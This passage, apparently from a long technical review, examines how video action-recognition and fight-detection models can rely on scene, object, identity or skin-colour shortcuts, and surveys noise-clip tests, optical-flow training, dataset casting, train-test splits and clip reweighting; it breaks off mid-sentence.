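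In one of CUE-Net's false alarms, a man makes punching movements but isn't in a fight. This is nearly the opposite of a scene shortcut. The model seems to have responded to something about the punch, either its movement or the posture, and made a mistake because a punch alone isn't a fight. Senadeera and colleagues take the clip as a sign that the model has learned the markers of violent action. The clip fits that view, but it is a single example chosen after the fact.

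Their second example is less convincing. CUE-Net made two errors on 400 test clips from Real-Life Violence, and one of those clips was mislabelled. It shows two people playing tennis, but the dataset labels it violent, and CUE-Net classified it as non-violent. The researchers conclude that the network has learned the dynamics of violence. But a network that recognised the court or the rackets would have classified the clip the same way.

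The effect of the cropping is somewhat better evidence. An earlier version of the network scored 92.0% on RWF-2000 without cropping and 92.5% with it, a difference of two clips, so a detector can do about as well with less of the surroundings. But the uncropped version may still have used the surroundings, and the cropped video still shows whatever is between and behind the people.

The error with the punching man also raises a problem of definition. The 2021 still-image paper defines a fight as two or more people using their bodies or objects with the intention of harming each other, and intention isn't a movement. Two friends sparring may throw the same punches as two strangers fighting, and a viewer might tell them apart by static cues such as boxing gloves, a ring or a smiling face. So even if a model can recognise a punch from movement alone, that isn't enough to identify a fight.

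Other collections define fighting differently. In 2020, Aktı and colleagues counted only fights serious enough for someone to intervene. Movies Fight counts acted fights. For DVD, a collection of 500 long videos with a label for every frame, Kollias and colleagues told annotators to include short pauses in which nobody strikes but people stay in a confrontational position, and to add a few frames before and after each violent event. A frame of two men glaring at each other can therefore be labelled violent in DVD, even if neither moves. A detector that fails on such frames may have learned a different definition of fighting rather than a shortcut.

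A detector can still mistake normal movements for pushes when people's appearance is hidden. In *Human Activity Recognition Method for Moderate Violence Detection*, Aparicio Borjas, Elías Nieto and colleagues (2026) built a push detector that uses only the angles of people's arms and torsos. In a small test of 88 clips from a high camera over a real street scene, it labelled 31% of normal movements as pushes. The researchers attribute the errors to the distance and viewpoint, which make the joints hard to locate.

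False alarms are a bigger problem in practice than on a balanced test set. CUE-Net raised 15 false alarms on 200 non-violent clips, a rate of 7.5%. A camera that runs all day records 17,280 five-second clips. At the same rate, the detector would raise about 1,300 false alarms a day. Ordinary footage is probably easier than the test clips, since much of it shows nobody, but 94% accuracy is not yet close to reliable detection.

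### Who appears in the fights

If the people in the violent clips look different from those in the other clips, a detector can learn to associate their appearance with violence. In *Data Augmentation for Fairness-Aware Machine Learning* (2022), Pastaltzidis and colleagues examined the RWF-2000 dataset for imbalances in skin colour and gender. They found that people from minority groups were overrepresented in the violent clips, and proposed adding synthetic examples to rebalance the data.

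An invented example shows how such an imbalance could do harm. Suppose darker-skinned people appear in 60% of the violent clips and 30% of the others, lighter-skinned people appear in the rest, and the two classes are equally large. When the movement in a clip is too blurred to help either way, a model that has learned these frequencies will estimate the probability of violence as

- 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3) = 67% for darker-skinned people
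- 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.7) = 36% for lighter-skinned people

With a cut-off of 50%, the model would raise an alarm for the first group but not for the second, even though the footage of both is equally uninformative. Its overall accuracy could still be high if most clips were clear.

The imbalance makes this shortcut possible, but it doesn't show that any detector uses it. The audit that changed only the skin of rendered figures doesn't show this either, because it tested general action classifiers rather than fight detectors.

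Kollias and colleagues criticise existing collections for concentrating on incidents that involve men. If men also dominate the non-violent clips, gender hardly predicts the label, and the main risk is that a detector performs badly on women because it has seen few of them fight. If women appear mainly in the non-violent clips, a model can learn that a woman's presence means no violence. To address the imbalance, their DVD dataset includes 200 videos with women, in both violent and non-violent events.

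### Has anyone tested a fight detector for recognising individuals?

No published study appears to have tested directly whether a fight detector recognises individual people and uses that to predict violence. The closest work, *Red Carpet to Fight Club*, introduces WildestFaces, a dataset for matching faces in violent videos to clean, posed photographs. Its models are meant to identify people, so their accuracy doesn't show which cues a fight detector uses.

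The way Cheng and colleagues split RWF-2000 provides some indirect evidence. They recorded each clip's source video to keep the same footage from appearing in both training and test. They also compared the clips' colours and checked the most similar 30% by hand, which should have caught many repeated uploads of one incident. Strangers on surveillance cameras rarely appear in two unrelated YouTube videos, so the training and test sets probably share few people. Recognising people from the training clips therefore can't contribute much to CUE-Net's 94%. Cues that many people share, such as skin colour or a type of clothing, could still contribute.

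Models are more likely to rely on recognising the players in Hockey Fight. Some professional hockey players fight far more often than others, their shirts carry numbers, and a random split can put the same player in both the training and test sets. But the close-up already reveals the label in most clips, so a network would gain little from learning who is fighting.

A fairly simple, direct test would be to compare the detector's scores on two sets of close-ups of ordinary play, one showing the players who fight most in the training clips and the other showing teammates who never fight in those clips. If the two sets matched in other respects, higher scores for the known fighters would suggest that the detector had learned to associate those players with violence.

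The SBU Kinect recordings would allow a cleaner but smaller test, because the participants kick, punch and push each other but also hug and shake hands. Researchers could use them for the two-model comparison suggested earlier for Anna's fights. With only seven people, the result would depend heavily on how each of them moves.

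## Can models recognise an action from movement alone?

Models can recognise many actions from movement alone if they are trained on clips that show little else. Most models trained on ordinary video fail when appearance is hidden, although people do well on the same clips. Hiding appearance blocks many shortcuts, but developers have to train the model on the altered input, and the model becomes less accurate on actions defined by the object involved.

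### Clips made of moving noise

Silhouettes and skeletons show a posture in every frame, so a model can name some actions from them without using movement. Ilic, Pock and Wildes (2022), in *Is Appearance Free Action Recognition Possible?*, made clips in which a single frame shows only coloured noise. They converted all 13,320 videos in UCF101 in three steps:

1. They filled the first frame with pixels of random colours.
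2. They used a network called RAFT to estimate the optical flow between neighbouring frames of the real video.
3. They moved the noise pixels along that flow to make each new frame, and filled any gaps with pixels from the first noise frame.

When someone in the real video raises an arm, an arm-shaped patch of noise moves upwards. If the viewer pauses the clip, the arm disappears.

An image network trained on single frames identified the action in 65.6% of the ordinary clips but only 1.1% of the noise clips, about the same as guessing among 101 actions. It reached 29.4% on single frames of optical flow, because optical flow reduces static cues but still shows the outline of a moving body.

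Ilic and colleagues then trained video networks on each version of the dataset. They also tested ten people on five actions that a single-frame network often confuses: swinging, lunges, push-ups, pull-ups and jumping jacks. The participants first saw four labelled examples of each action in each format.

| | 101 actions, ordinary | 101 actions, noise | Five actions, ordinary | Five actions, noise |
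|---|---|---|---|---|
| MViT | 82.9% | 39.8% | 95.1% | 22.2% |
| SlowFast | 82.9% | 55.4% | 91.0% | 70.2% |
| X3D-M | 81.5% | 58.2% | 98.8% | 71.5% |
| E2S-X3D | 85.7% | 73.9% | 99.4% | 90.8% |
| People | not tested | not tested | 98.9% | 89.8% |

The existing video networks scored between 28.9% and 58.2% on the 101 noise actions, so all of them learned something from movement. MViT scored barely above chance on the five noise actions, which is odd because it can correctly classify 40% of clips from 101 actions. Its training on the small set probably failed.

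E2S-X3D, a two-stream network designed by the researchers, matched the human score. It merges the features from frames and flow before choosing a label. When the researchers gave both streams ordinary frames, accuracy on the 101 noise actions fell by 30.7 points, so its advantage came from the flow rather than its extra size. However, the test favours this design because E2S-X3D computes its flow with RAFT, the same network that supplied the movement for the noise clips.

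### People and models without practice

Those people and networks had all practised on noise clips. In April 2026, Kumar and Giese, in *Appearance-free Action Recognition*, tested people and networks without that practice. They showed 22 people four ordinary clips of each of the five actions, then tested them on 75 ordinary clips and on altered versions of those clips. They pretrained the networks on Kinetics, then trained them on ordinary clips of the five actions.

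In the 2022 clips, the background noise stays still when the camera does, so the moving body stands out and its shape becomes visible over time. The researchers also made a second kind of altered clip with 500 sparse dots, each of which lasts at most eight frames before reappearing somewhere else. This flickering makes it harder to separate the body from the background.

| | Ordinary | Dense noise | Flickering dots |
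|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 84.0% | 78.7% |
| CG2-X3D | 94.8% | 68.4% | 64.3% |
| CG2-X3D without its gate | 96.4% | 60.7% | 33.5% |
| CG2-X3D, flow stream only | 76.9% | 67.6% | 60.9% |
| CG2-X3D, colour stream only | 95.5% | 24.9% | 19.7% |
| E2S-X3D | 99.7% | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| SlowFast | 90.9% | 30.5% | 21.8% |
| MViTv2 | 100% | 26.8% | 20.9% |

Guessing would give 20%. MViTv2 made no mistakes on ordinary clips but did little better than guessing on the altered ones.

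CG2-X3D is Kumar and Giese's own two-stream network. Its flow stream has a coherence gate, which suppresses movement that doesn't match its surroundings. Around each pixel, the gate takes the directions of flow in a window of 9 by 9 pixels, represents each as an arrow **n** of length 1, and measures the length of their average:

c = ‖ (1/81) Σ **n** ‖

*c* is 1 if all 81 arrows point the same way, and about 0.1 if they point in unrelated directions, because they then nearly cancel. The gate removes flow where *c* is below 0.3, so it keeps the movement of an arm and discards most of the flicker. Without the gate, accuracy on the flickering dots fell by almost half.

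A network that fails on these clips may still use movement in ordinary video. It might follow the edges of limbs, which the noise clips lack. The flow stream avoids this problem because the flow computed from noise clips resembles the flow from ordinary clips. Part of its advantage may therefore come from receiving familiar input.

The people had an advantage too, since they had just watched the ordinary versions of the same clips. Kumar and Giese suggest using new clips as a harder test. The test also included only five actions, so it doesn't measure how well people or models would do with a longer list.

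Multimodal language models have done badly on similar tests. *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and other models on dots that marked the joints of a moving person. The models picked the right action out of three about 34–41% of the time, while two human raters averaged 93%. But the models saw only eight consecutive frames, about a quarter of a second at 30 frames per second, which is too short to show much of a dance or a climb up a ladder.

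In *Time Blindness*, Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) hid words, objects and scenes in moving noise. People identified 98% of them, while every model, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored zero. However, the test doesn't involve naming actions, and newer models than those in either study may do better.

### How much of a network responds to movement

Tests with noise clips don't show whether a network trained on ordinary video encodes movement. *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode* (Kowal, Siam and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that examines the features directly. The static and dynamic units described earlier come from this method. It uses static pairs of clips, which differ only in the order of their frames, and dynamic pairs, which differ only in painted style.

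For each kind of pair, the researchers correlated every unit's responses to the two videos and combined the results into a score *S* for the layer. Identical videos give a score of 1. They then converted the scores into percentages, so that the static share, for example, is

exp(S_static) / [ exp(S_static) + exp(S_dynamic) + exp(1) ]

This formula makes differences look small. A layer completely unaffected by frame order (S_static = 1), with uncorrelated responses to the two styles (S_dynamic = 0), would score only 42% static and 16% dynamic. SlowOnly, a network that receives widely spaced frames, scored 38.4% static and 21.4% dynamic after training on Kinetics. Those scores correspond to correlations of about 0.95 for static pairs and 0.37 for dynamic pairs, so shuffling the frames hardly changed the features in its last layer.

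Most of the networks had this static bias, whether convolutional or transformer-based. The main exception was the fast branch of SlowFast, which receives many closely spaced frames. It encoded more dynamic information when trained with the slow branch than alone.

The method may overstate how much a network responds to movement. Repainting a video changes colours and textures but preserves outlines, so a unit that responds to the shape of a body can count as dynamic. Ilic and colleagues make a similar objection to earlier work with restyled videos, and their noise clips avoid the problem.

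### Punching a bag and punching a person

If a model has learned what punching looks like, it should recognise a punch whatever the target. *Punching Bag vs. Punching Person* (Abdullah, Claypoole and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving each clip two labels. The coarse label is the general motion, such as "punching", and the fine label adds the context, such as "punching bag" or "punching person".

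The researchers divided the fine labels into two sets that share the same coarse labels. They trained a model to predict the coarse label on one set, then tested it on new clips from that set (known context) and on clips from the other set (unknown context). They repeated the test with the sets reversed and averaged the results.

The experiments used three datasets. One came from Kinetics and has 41 coarse labels, and another came from Something-Something and has 26. The third has 20 coarse labels and shows computer-generated shapes that rise, fall, merge and so on. Each cell in the table gives accuracy in known contexts, then in unknown contexts.

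| Model | Kinetics | Something-Something | Synthetic shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 95.0% → 63.7% | 79.9% → 45.8% | 99.1% → 70.2% |
| X3D | 81.2% → 49.9% | 72.7% → 41.8% | 93.7% → 58.5% |
| SlowFast | 81.7% → 50.3% | 57.7% → 35.2% | 89.3% → 46.9% |
| FROSTER | 96.0% → 69.2% | 57.7% → 30.7% | 89.4% → 31.8% |

All 13 models lost accuracy in unknown contexts, by 19 to 33 points on Kinetics, 13 to 34 on Something-Something and 20 to 58 on the synthetic shapes. They still scored far above chance, which is 5% or less on each dataset, so much of what they learned transferred.

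The drops measure more than reliance on context, because the movement often changes with the context. Someone cleaning a gutter moves differently from someone cleaning a floor, though both count as "cleaning". Even in the synthetic dataset, the fine labels can differ in the path of a shape or the number of shapes.

In a second experiment, Abdullah and colleagues changed only the background, replacing the realistic backgrounds in the synthetic dataset with plain ones for both training and testing. All 13 models improved on a score that combines known and unknown contexts. SlowFast's score rose from 61.5 to 72.7 and AIM's from 82.2 to 84.0. The realistic backgrounds clearly interfered, but perhaps only because they made the shapes harder to see.

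Models that match videos to text can also choose among fine labels they never trained on. On Kinetics, one such model, EZ-CLIP, correctly named 74.0% of these unfamiliar fine actions but only 66.7% of the coarse actions in unknown contexts, even though it had more fine labels to choose from. The fine labels may have helped by mentioning objects, such as a goat or candles, which its attention maps highlighted. On Something-Something, where the labels say "something" instead of naming objects, none of the five text-matching models reached 30% on unfamiliar fine actions.

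### Training on optical flow instead of ordinary video

*Motion representations for privacy-aware cross-domain action recognition* (Benschop, van Gemert and colleagues, Delft University of Technology, June 2026) tested how well a model performs without ordinary frames. The researchers trained I3D networks on Kinetics using optical flow, either alone or with motion-history images.

A motion-history image records where something moved recently. If a pixel's brightness changes by more than 15 levels between consecutive frames, its value in the motion-history image becomes 25. Otherwise the value falls by 1 per frame until it reaches zero. A moving arm therefore leaves a bright trail that fades over 25 frames.

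The networks learned to place each video close to a text description of its action. They could then label clips from other datasets by finding the closest label, without training on those datasets. The next table reports the results of this zero-shot test, although Kinetics contains some of the same actions as those datasets.

| Model | Input | HMDB-51 | UCF-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | Flow | 30.7% | 52.2% |
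| I3D | Flow and motion history | 30.6% | 52.6% |
| R(2+1)D | Ordinary video | 22.5% | 44.5% |
| TC-CLIP | Ordinary video, with CLIP pretraining | 56.0% | 85.4% |

TC-CLIP's large lead may come more from pretraining on images and text than from using appearance. R(2+1)D had no such pretraining and did worse than the flow networks, but it is an older network with a different training method. Benschop and colleagues also gave both kinds of model 16 labelled clips per action from the new datasets. After this, the network with flow and motion history reached 52.3% on HMDB-51 and 83.7% on UCF-101, compared with 49.7% and 81.3% for R(2+1)D.

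Flow also did well in a cross-dataset test with 12 shared actions, where training included unlabelled clips from the second dataset. With HMDB as the first dataset and UCF as the second, the flow network scored 91.6% and R(2+1)D scored 85.5%. With the datasets swapped, they scored 82.8% and 76.2%. The two networks differ in design, so the input may not explain the whole gap, but these results suggest that removing appearance information need not reduce accuracy much when the dataset changes.

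Accuracy falls most for actions that differ mainly in the object used. For example, Benschop and colleagues' model confused playing the guitar and playing the sitar because the hand movements are nearly the same.

Actions that differ in direction, such as opening and closing, lose much less. *The TIME Machine* (Skackauskas, Hao and Sevilla-Lara, 2026) trained a model only on the paths of points in simulated scenes of colliding shapes, by having it reconstruct hidden paths. On Something-Something actions that movement alone can distinguish, the model performed about as well as V-JEPA 2, which was trained on far more video, all of it including appearance.

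### Does flow hide skin colour?

Benschop and colleagues also trained networks to predict personal attributes from 515 labelled HMDB-51 videos. The scores are F1 averaged over each attribute's categories, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Basis for the prediction | Skin colour | Gender | Visibility of the face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common category | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| The action label alone | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
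| Ordinary frames | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Flow | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Flow and motion history | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.52 |

The network predicted skin colour from flow with close to chance accuracy. A fight detector trained on unbalanced footage might associate skin colour with violence, but it would have little opportunity to do so if it received only flow. The network predicted gender from flow much more accurately than always guessing the most common category would, but no more accurately than predicting it from the action label. It may therefore have learned only which actions men and women perform in this dataset.

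The privacy test used a single frame for each prediction, so it doesn't show what a network could learn about a person from several seconds of movement.

### Separating static information during training

Developers can also keep ordinary video as the input and train the network to rely less on static cues. A two-stream design isn't enough for this. *SemanticMoments* (2026) argues that when both streams learn from the same action labels, the network comes to depend on the appearance stream because that stream predicts the labels more reliably.

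In September 2025, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed a method that penalises the overlap between two networks:

1. A static network receives clips with their frames shuffled, or one frame repeated, so it can't use the order of events.
2. The main network receives the normal clip. Its training penalises statistical dependence between its features and those of the static network.
3. The static network trains in the opposite direction, to keep its features as dependent on the main network's as possible. This makes the overlap harder to hide.
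4. A further penalty discourages the main network from encoding the kind of place, using the gradient reversal described earlier for identity.

The main network minimises roughly

L = L_action + λ · D(f_main, f_static) − β · L_scene

Here *D* measures the dependence between the two sets of features, and L_scene is the error in predicting the place. The table shows results with and without this scene penalty. The last two columns show results on clips with swapped backgrounds, as in the HAT tests.

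| Actions | Training | Ordinary clips | Names the person's action | Names the background's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 from Kinetics | Standard | 80.9% | 9.6% | 36.3% |
| | Separation | 74.5% | 16.1% | 30.7% |
| | Separation and scene penalty | 73.9% | 14.6% | 29.4% |
| All of UCF101 | Standard | 91.8% | 19.6% | 32.7% |
| | Separation | 91.3% | 25.7% | 25.7% |
| | Separation and scene penalty | 91.6% | 25.5% | 27.5% |

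Separation reduced reliance on the background in both cases. Ordinary accuracy barely fell on UCF101 but dropped by more than 6 points on the Kinetics actions, which is surprising because people find those actions hard to recognise when the frames are out of order. If the network had replaced scene cues with movement, its accuracy on them should have fallen less. On 13 UCF101 actions chosen for a similar reason, ordinary accuracy did rise, from 80.1% to 83.8%.

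The scene penalty, which Kobayashi and colleagues emphasise, lowered background errors on the Kinetics actions but raised them on UCF101. Swapped backgrounds can't show whether the network also relies less on clothes. Testing it on the frozen clips used for StillMix and ALBAR would help to show this.

### What hidden appearance still reveals

Every kind of input that suppresses appearance still leaves some shortcuts available. Silhouettes keep body shape and posture. Benschop and colleagues point out that motion-history images can also show contours and clothing patterns when someone moves close to the camera.

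Edge images hide colour but keep much of the scene. In *MoExDA*, Sugimoto, Ding and Tamaki (2025) proposed them as a lighter alternative to noise clips, which take a lot of computation and produce models that don't work on ordinary frames. On 50 Kinetics actions, a network scored 68.8% with edges and 82.7% with colour. With the person removed, the edge network still kept 73% of its accuracy, and the colour network kept 84%. The outlines of a pool or a basketball court are apparently enough to suggest the action.

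Skeletons hide more, but software has to find the joints first. When Benschop and colleagues tried pose estimation on UCF-Crime, a collection of surveillance videos, the results were unusable for almost every video. Blur, low resolution, poor lighting and people blocking one another can all cause such failures. Fights are particularly hard because the people overlap and move quickly. A skeleton model that works well in a laboratory may therefore get little usable input from a street camera.

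Optical flow doesn't require locating joints, but it records the camera's movement as well as people's. The viewpoint and the person's size in the picture can also reveal where a clip came from.

Movement can itself identify a person, as Lei and colleagues found with basketball players represented as skeletons. Developers who remove appearance from their data therefore still need to test their models on people who weren't in the training data.

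## Which choices in building a dataset make the shortcut more or less likely?

A shortcut becomes more likely when an action in the dataset tends to appear with particular people, places or objects. Developers can break most of these links by having the same people perform every action in the same places and clothes. A careful train-test split can reveal some of the links but doesn't break them.

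### Labels that differ only in movement

The choice of labels can create a shortcut. UCF101 has separate labels for playing the cello, flute, guitar, piano, sitar, violin and several other instruments, so a model only needs to recognise the instrument to tell them apart. Filming everything in one place doesn't remove this shortcut if the labels involve different objects. Li and colleagues give the example of MPII-Cooking, which was filmed in a single kitchen with a fixed camera, but where "cutting" and "opening" still involve different objects.

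They built Diving48 to avoid this problem. Its 48 labels are dives defined by FINA, the sport's governing body, and each combines a take-off, a number of somersaults, a number of twists and a body position in flight. Some labels differ only in the number of somersaults. The researchers made the dataset in three steps:

1. They downloaded videos of major competitions and cut them into pieces of about a minute.
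2. Paid online workers copied the information board that appears before each dive, which gives the type of dive and therefore the label.
3. Three workers marked where each dive starts and ends, and a majority vote settled disagreements.

The result was 18,404 clips. Trimming them matters, because a board left in the clip would give away the answer.

The setting and clothing are poor clues to the label because every dive has a board, a pool and spectators, and divers dress alike, with many of them in each competition. Taken as a natural logarithm, the object bias of 1.48 means that object features from still frames identify about 9% of dives, compared with 2% for guessing. The same features identify 46% of clips in HMDB51, even though it has slightly more labels (51) than the diving dataset.

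A 3D convolutional network scored 11.5% when given 8 frames of a dive and 27.6% when given 64. Some of that gain may come from the extra postures, since a single frame can show whether a diver is tucked or straight.

Developers can also pick labels from an existing dataset to reduce the bias. Object features correctly classify about 98% of clips for three random UCF101 labels, but only about 58% for three labels that Li and colleagues chose to minimise the bias. Guessing would get 33%. On ActivityNet, their search picked hanging wallpaper, installing carpet and painting, which are all household jobs. But the search has to compare combinations of labels, so they tried it only for sets of three.

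A model can sometimes tell apart actions with similar labels without using movement. *NTU RGB+D 120* (Liu, Shahroudy and colleagues, 2019) includes "put on a backpack" and "put on a jacket", which share a movement, so a model can distinguish them by the object. The dataset also includes "take something out of a backpack", and distinguishing this from "put on a backpack" does test whether a model recognises movement, because the object is the same.

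### Casting: who performs what

If everyone in the dataset performs every action equally often, identity alone can't predict the label. But a model trained on many clips of a few people can still memorise how each person looks during each action.

The SYSU dataset is at the opposite extreme. *DeepActsNet* (2020) describes it as 480 clips of 40 people performing 12 activities, or one clip per person per activity. One standard test on SYSU uses half of each activity's clips for training and half for testing, so the same people appear in both. But if Anna's drinking clip is in the test set, the training set has no clip of her drinking. A model that recognises Anna and predicts one of the activities from her training clips will therefore always be wrong.

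Larger collections usually include many more clips of each person. In *NTU RGB+D*, Shahroudy, Liu and colleagues (2016) asked 40 people to perform each of 60 actions twice in front of three cameras. They collected 56,880 clips, an average of 1,422 per person. Because the three cameras filmed at the same time, these clips show only 18,960 separate performances.

Extending a balanced dataset can unbalance it. NTU RGB+D 120 added 57,600 clips, 66 people and 15 camera setups to the original collection. According to *DeepActsNet*, the added recordings cover 60 additional actions. If they cover only those, the original actions never appear with a new person or in a new setup. A model that recognised a new person or setup could then rule out half of the 120 labels. Developers could avoid this by asking the new people to repeat some of the old actions.

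### Recording: rooms, clothes and empty shots

If people fight in one room and hug in another, or change clothes between the two activities, a model can predict the label from the room or the clothes. Repeating the activities with the rooms and clothes swapped breaks both links, but each person has to make the swap. Otherwise, a model could use the same shortcut as with Anna and Ben's shirts.

Camera work can also create a shortcut. If the operator zooms in when a fight starts, the dataset will have the same shortcut as Hockey Fight. A fixed camera avoids this, as long as all clips have the same length and video compression.

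Footage of a place with nobody in it shows how much a model can infer from the background alone. *The PanAf-FGBG Dataset* (Brookes, Kukushkin and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of its 5,070 fifteen-second clips of wild chimpanzees with an empty shot from the same camera, usually taken within an hour of the clip. The clips come from motion-triggered cameras at 389 locations in Africa.

The researchers trained some networks on the chimpanzee clips and others on the empty shots, each of which kept the behaviour labels of its paired chimpanzee clip. They then tested every network on chimpanzee clips. The scores are mean average precision, which measures how well a network ranks the clips that show each behaviour above those that don't.

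| Network | Training clips | Same cameras in the test | New cameras in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No video, label frequencies only | none | 14.7 | 14.9 |
| 3D ResNet-50 | Chimpanzees | 49.3 | 30.9 |
| 3D ResNet-50 | Empty shots | 31.7 | 21.4 |
| MViT-V2 | Chimpanzees | 51.5 | 35.3 |
| MViT-V2 | Empty shots | 32.7 | 24.0 |

Brookes and colleagues report that networks trained on empty background shots reach about 65% of the ordinary score. This figure overstates the role of the background, because guessing from label frequencies already scores about 15. The background-trained networks achieve about 49% of the ordinary improvement over that guess on familiar cameras and 41–45% on new ones. Some of the link between place and behaviour therefore carries over to new locations, as one would expect if chimpanzees climb where there are trees and feed at termite mounds.

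The researchers also made artificial backgrounds by painting over the chimpanzee with the frame's average colour. Networks trained on these scored up to about two points higher than those trained on real empty shots, possibly because the painted patch still shows the animal's outline. If so, real empty shots are a better test of the background alone.

Empty shots can also improve training. If *z_clip* and *z_empty* are a network's features for the two videos in a pair, Brookes and colleagues trained the classifier on

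z = z_clip − (1 − α) · z_empty

They raised α from 0 to 1 during training, so the background was fully subtracted at first and not at all by the end. The finished network therefore doesn't need an empty shot. A steady increase in α raised the score on new cameras from 30.9 to 36.3 for the 3D ResNet and from 35.3 to 39.0 for MViT-V2.

### Rendering people instead of filming them

Computer graphics make it easy to show every person performing every action. *NOVAction23* (2024) introduces 1,105 synthetic people who differ in build, skin tone, hair and clothes.

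Each person performs all 23 motions in one place at one time of day, so a model cannot predict the action from the person or the place. The dataset has 25,415 clips covering 20 actions.

The researchers added these clips to the NTU recordings of the same 20 actions and trained three networks on skeletons. The best network, SlowOnly, improved only from 95% to 96% on new people from NTU, but from 40% to 75% on 100 YouTube clips. With only a quarter of the synthetic people, it reached 67% on the YouTube clips. Each extra person also brought 23 extra clips, so these results don't show whether adding people matters more than adding clips.

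The synthetic clips may have helped mainly because they show better kicks, rather than because of balanced casting. The researchers note that some NTU actors barely lifted their legs for a side kick. The benefit also depended on using skeletons. SlowOnly, trained on synthetic clips alone, scored 74% on the YouTube clips when given skeletons and 35% when given colour video.

Synthetic people also move too much alike. The software blends four versions of each motion, which differ in speed and in how widely the arms spread. Such clips keep a model from learning personal habits of movement, but also from learning how much real people vary.

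Kim, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *How Transferable are Video Representations Based on Synthetic Data*, tested whether synthetic video can replace real video in pretraining. Their benchmark, SynAPT, has 150 synthetic actions with 1,000 clips each. They pretrained one network on it and another on an equally large part of Kinetics, then trained both further on six real datasets. The table gives results for the TSN network, next to the accuracy of a simple classifier using features from a network trained on photographs.

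| Final dataset | Photograph features | Kinetics pretraining | Synthetic pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 65.3% | 86.2% | 83.4% |
| HMDB51 | 38.6% | 57.5% | 54.4% |
| Something-Something (half the labels) | 13.7% | 48.5% | 49.7% |
| Diving48 | 11.0% | 62.8% | 63.5% |
| Ikea furniture assembly | 34.8% | 42.1% | 42.7% |
| UAV-Human (filmed from drones) | 2.6% | 32.5% | 35.6% |

Pretraining on Kinetics worked better for the two datasets with the most static bias, and pretraining on synthetic video worked better for the other four. Kim and colleagues conclude that real video mainly adds knowledge of objects and scenes. The pattern supports this, but for three of those four datasets the difference was about a point or less. When the model was a transformer also trained on photographs, synthetic pretraining did 1.5 points worse than Kinetics pretraining on Diving48.

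### Choosing the clips without the action

A fight detector also needs clips without fights, known as negatives. Taking them from the same videos as the fights, as VFD-2000 does, removes many of the differences between sources.

The most useful negative examples look as much like a fight as possible without being one. People hugging stand close together and touch, for example, and friends play-fighting swing their arms. But a dataset with only these negatives might contain no empty streets or queues at bus stops, so it should include ordinary scenes as well.

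Choosing hard negatives, wrong answers that are easily confused with the correct one, can create a new shortcut. *VideoNet* used GPT-4.5 to choose these negatives and then to check them for predictable patterns, such as an action that appears as a negative too often. If juggling were a wrong answer in hundreds of questions and a right answer in only a few, a model could learn to reject it without watching the video. *VideoNet* also checked for pairs of actions likely to occur in the same short clip, since the "wrong" answer might then be right.

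### What the official splits keep apart

Clips from one recording belong on the same side of the split. Developers can arrange this without knowing who is in each video, as UCF101 shows. In *UCF101*, Soomro, Zamir and Shah (2012) divided the clips of each action into 25 groups of four to seven that share features such as the background or the actors. According to the dataset's official page, CRCV's *UCF101*, each group comes from one long video, and splitting a group would inflate the score.

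Each of the three official splits tests on seven groups per action and trains on the other 18 (*Review of Action Recognition and Detection Methods*, 2016). The test groups are 1–7, 8–14 and 15–21 (*Gradient Boundary Histograms for Action Recognition*, 2014), so groups 22–25 never appear in a test.

These splits separate source videos, but they don't remove the link between actions and objects. For example, a piano can still indicate the action in a new video. Li and colleagues used the official splits and found that object features could identify the action in about 75% of UCF101 clips.

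NTU RGB+D has two official tests. In the cross-subject test, a model trains on 20 people and is tested on the other 20. In the cross-view test, it trains on footage from two cameras and is tested on footage from the third. All three cameras filmed each performance, so every cross-view test clip shows a performance that is already in the training data from another angle. A high cross-view score is therefore evidence that a model can handle a new viewpoint, but not that it can recognize actions performed by new people.

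NTU RGB+D 120 replaced the cross-view test with a cross-setup test, which trains on the 16 even-numbered setups and tests on the 16 odd-numbered ones. Each setup has its own location, background and camera position. The same person can appear in both training and test clips, and many people probably do, because the clip counts in the original dataset imply about four setups per person.

| Split | What it keeps apart | What training and test can share |
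|---|---|---|
| UCF101, official | Source videos | Objects, types of place, perhaps people |
| NTU, cross-subject | People | Rooms and camera positions |
| NTU, cross-view | Cameras | People, rooms, clothes and performances |
| NTU 120, cross-setup | Recording setups | People |
| Diving48, official | Individual clips | Competitions and divers |

On NTU RGB+D 120, a network using colour video scored 58.5% on new people and 54.8% on new setups. A skeleton network did slightly better on new setups (57.9%) than on new people (55.7%). Liu and colleagues attribute the colour network's lower score on new setups to changes in viewpoint and background. The skeleton network's scores fit this explanation, since skeletons contain no background, but the two tests also use different training data.

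Diving48 has carefully chosen labels, but its split between training and test data is weak. Li and colleagues spread each competition over both sets so that neither would favour particular competitions, which means the same diver can appear in both. The original broadcasts also replay dives from other angles, so a replay of a training dive could end up in the test set unless the researchers removed it.

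Hockey Fight has a similar weakness when researchers split it at random, because one clip from a match can end up in the training set and another in the test set. *2D bidirectional gated recurrent unit convolutional Neural networks for end-to-end violence detection* (2024) splits the dataset this way.

Developers who know who is in each clip can split the data by person. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) criticises a gesture study that split individual frames at random, which put everyone on both sides of the split. It recommends the approach used for HaGRID, a collection of hand-gesture images split by user ID into 76% training, 9% validation and 15% test data.

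Validation data should also exclude people who appear in the training data. Developers use validation results to choose a model's settings, so sharing people between the two sets may lead them to choose the settings that are best for memorising people. *Quo Vadis, Skeleton Action Recognition* (2020) avoids this on NTU RGB+D 120 by setting aside 11 of the 53 training people for validation.

### Reweighting a finished collection

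Developers who can't film again can change how much each clip counts. *REPAIR* gives every clip a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights in a loop:

1. A frozen network trained on photographs turns the frames into static features.
2. A linear classifier learns to name the action from these features, with each clip counting according to its weight.
3. The procedure lowers the weights of clips that the classifier finds easy and raises those of clips it gets wrong.
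4. Steps 2 and 3 alternate until the weights settle.

The quantity that the weights minimise, while the classifier tries to maximise it, is

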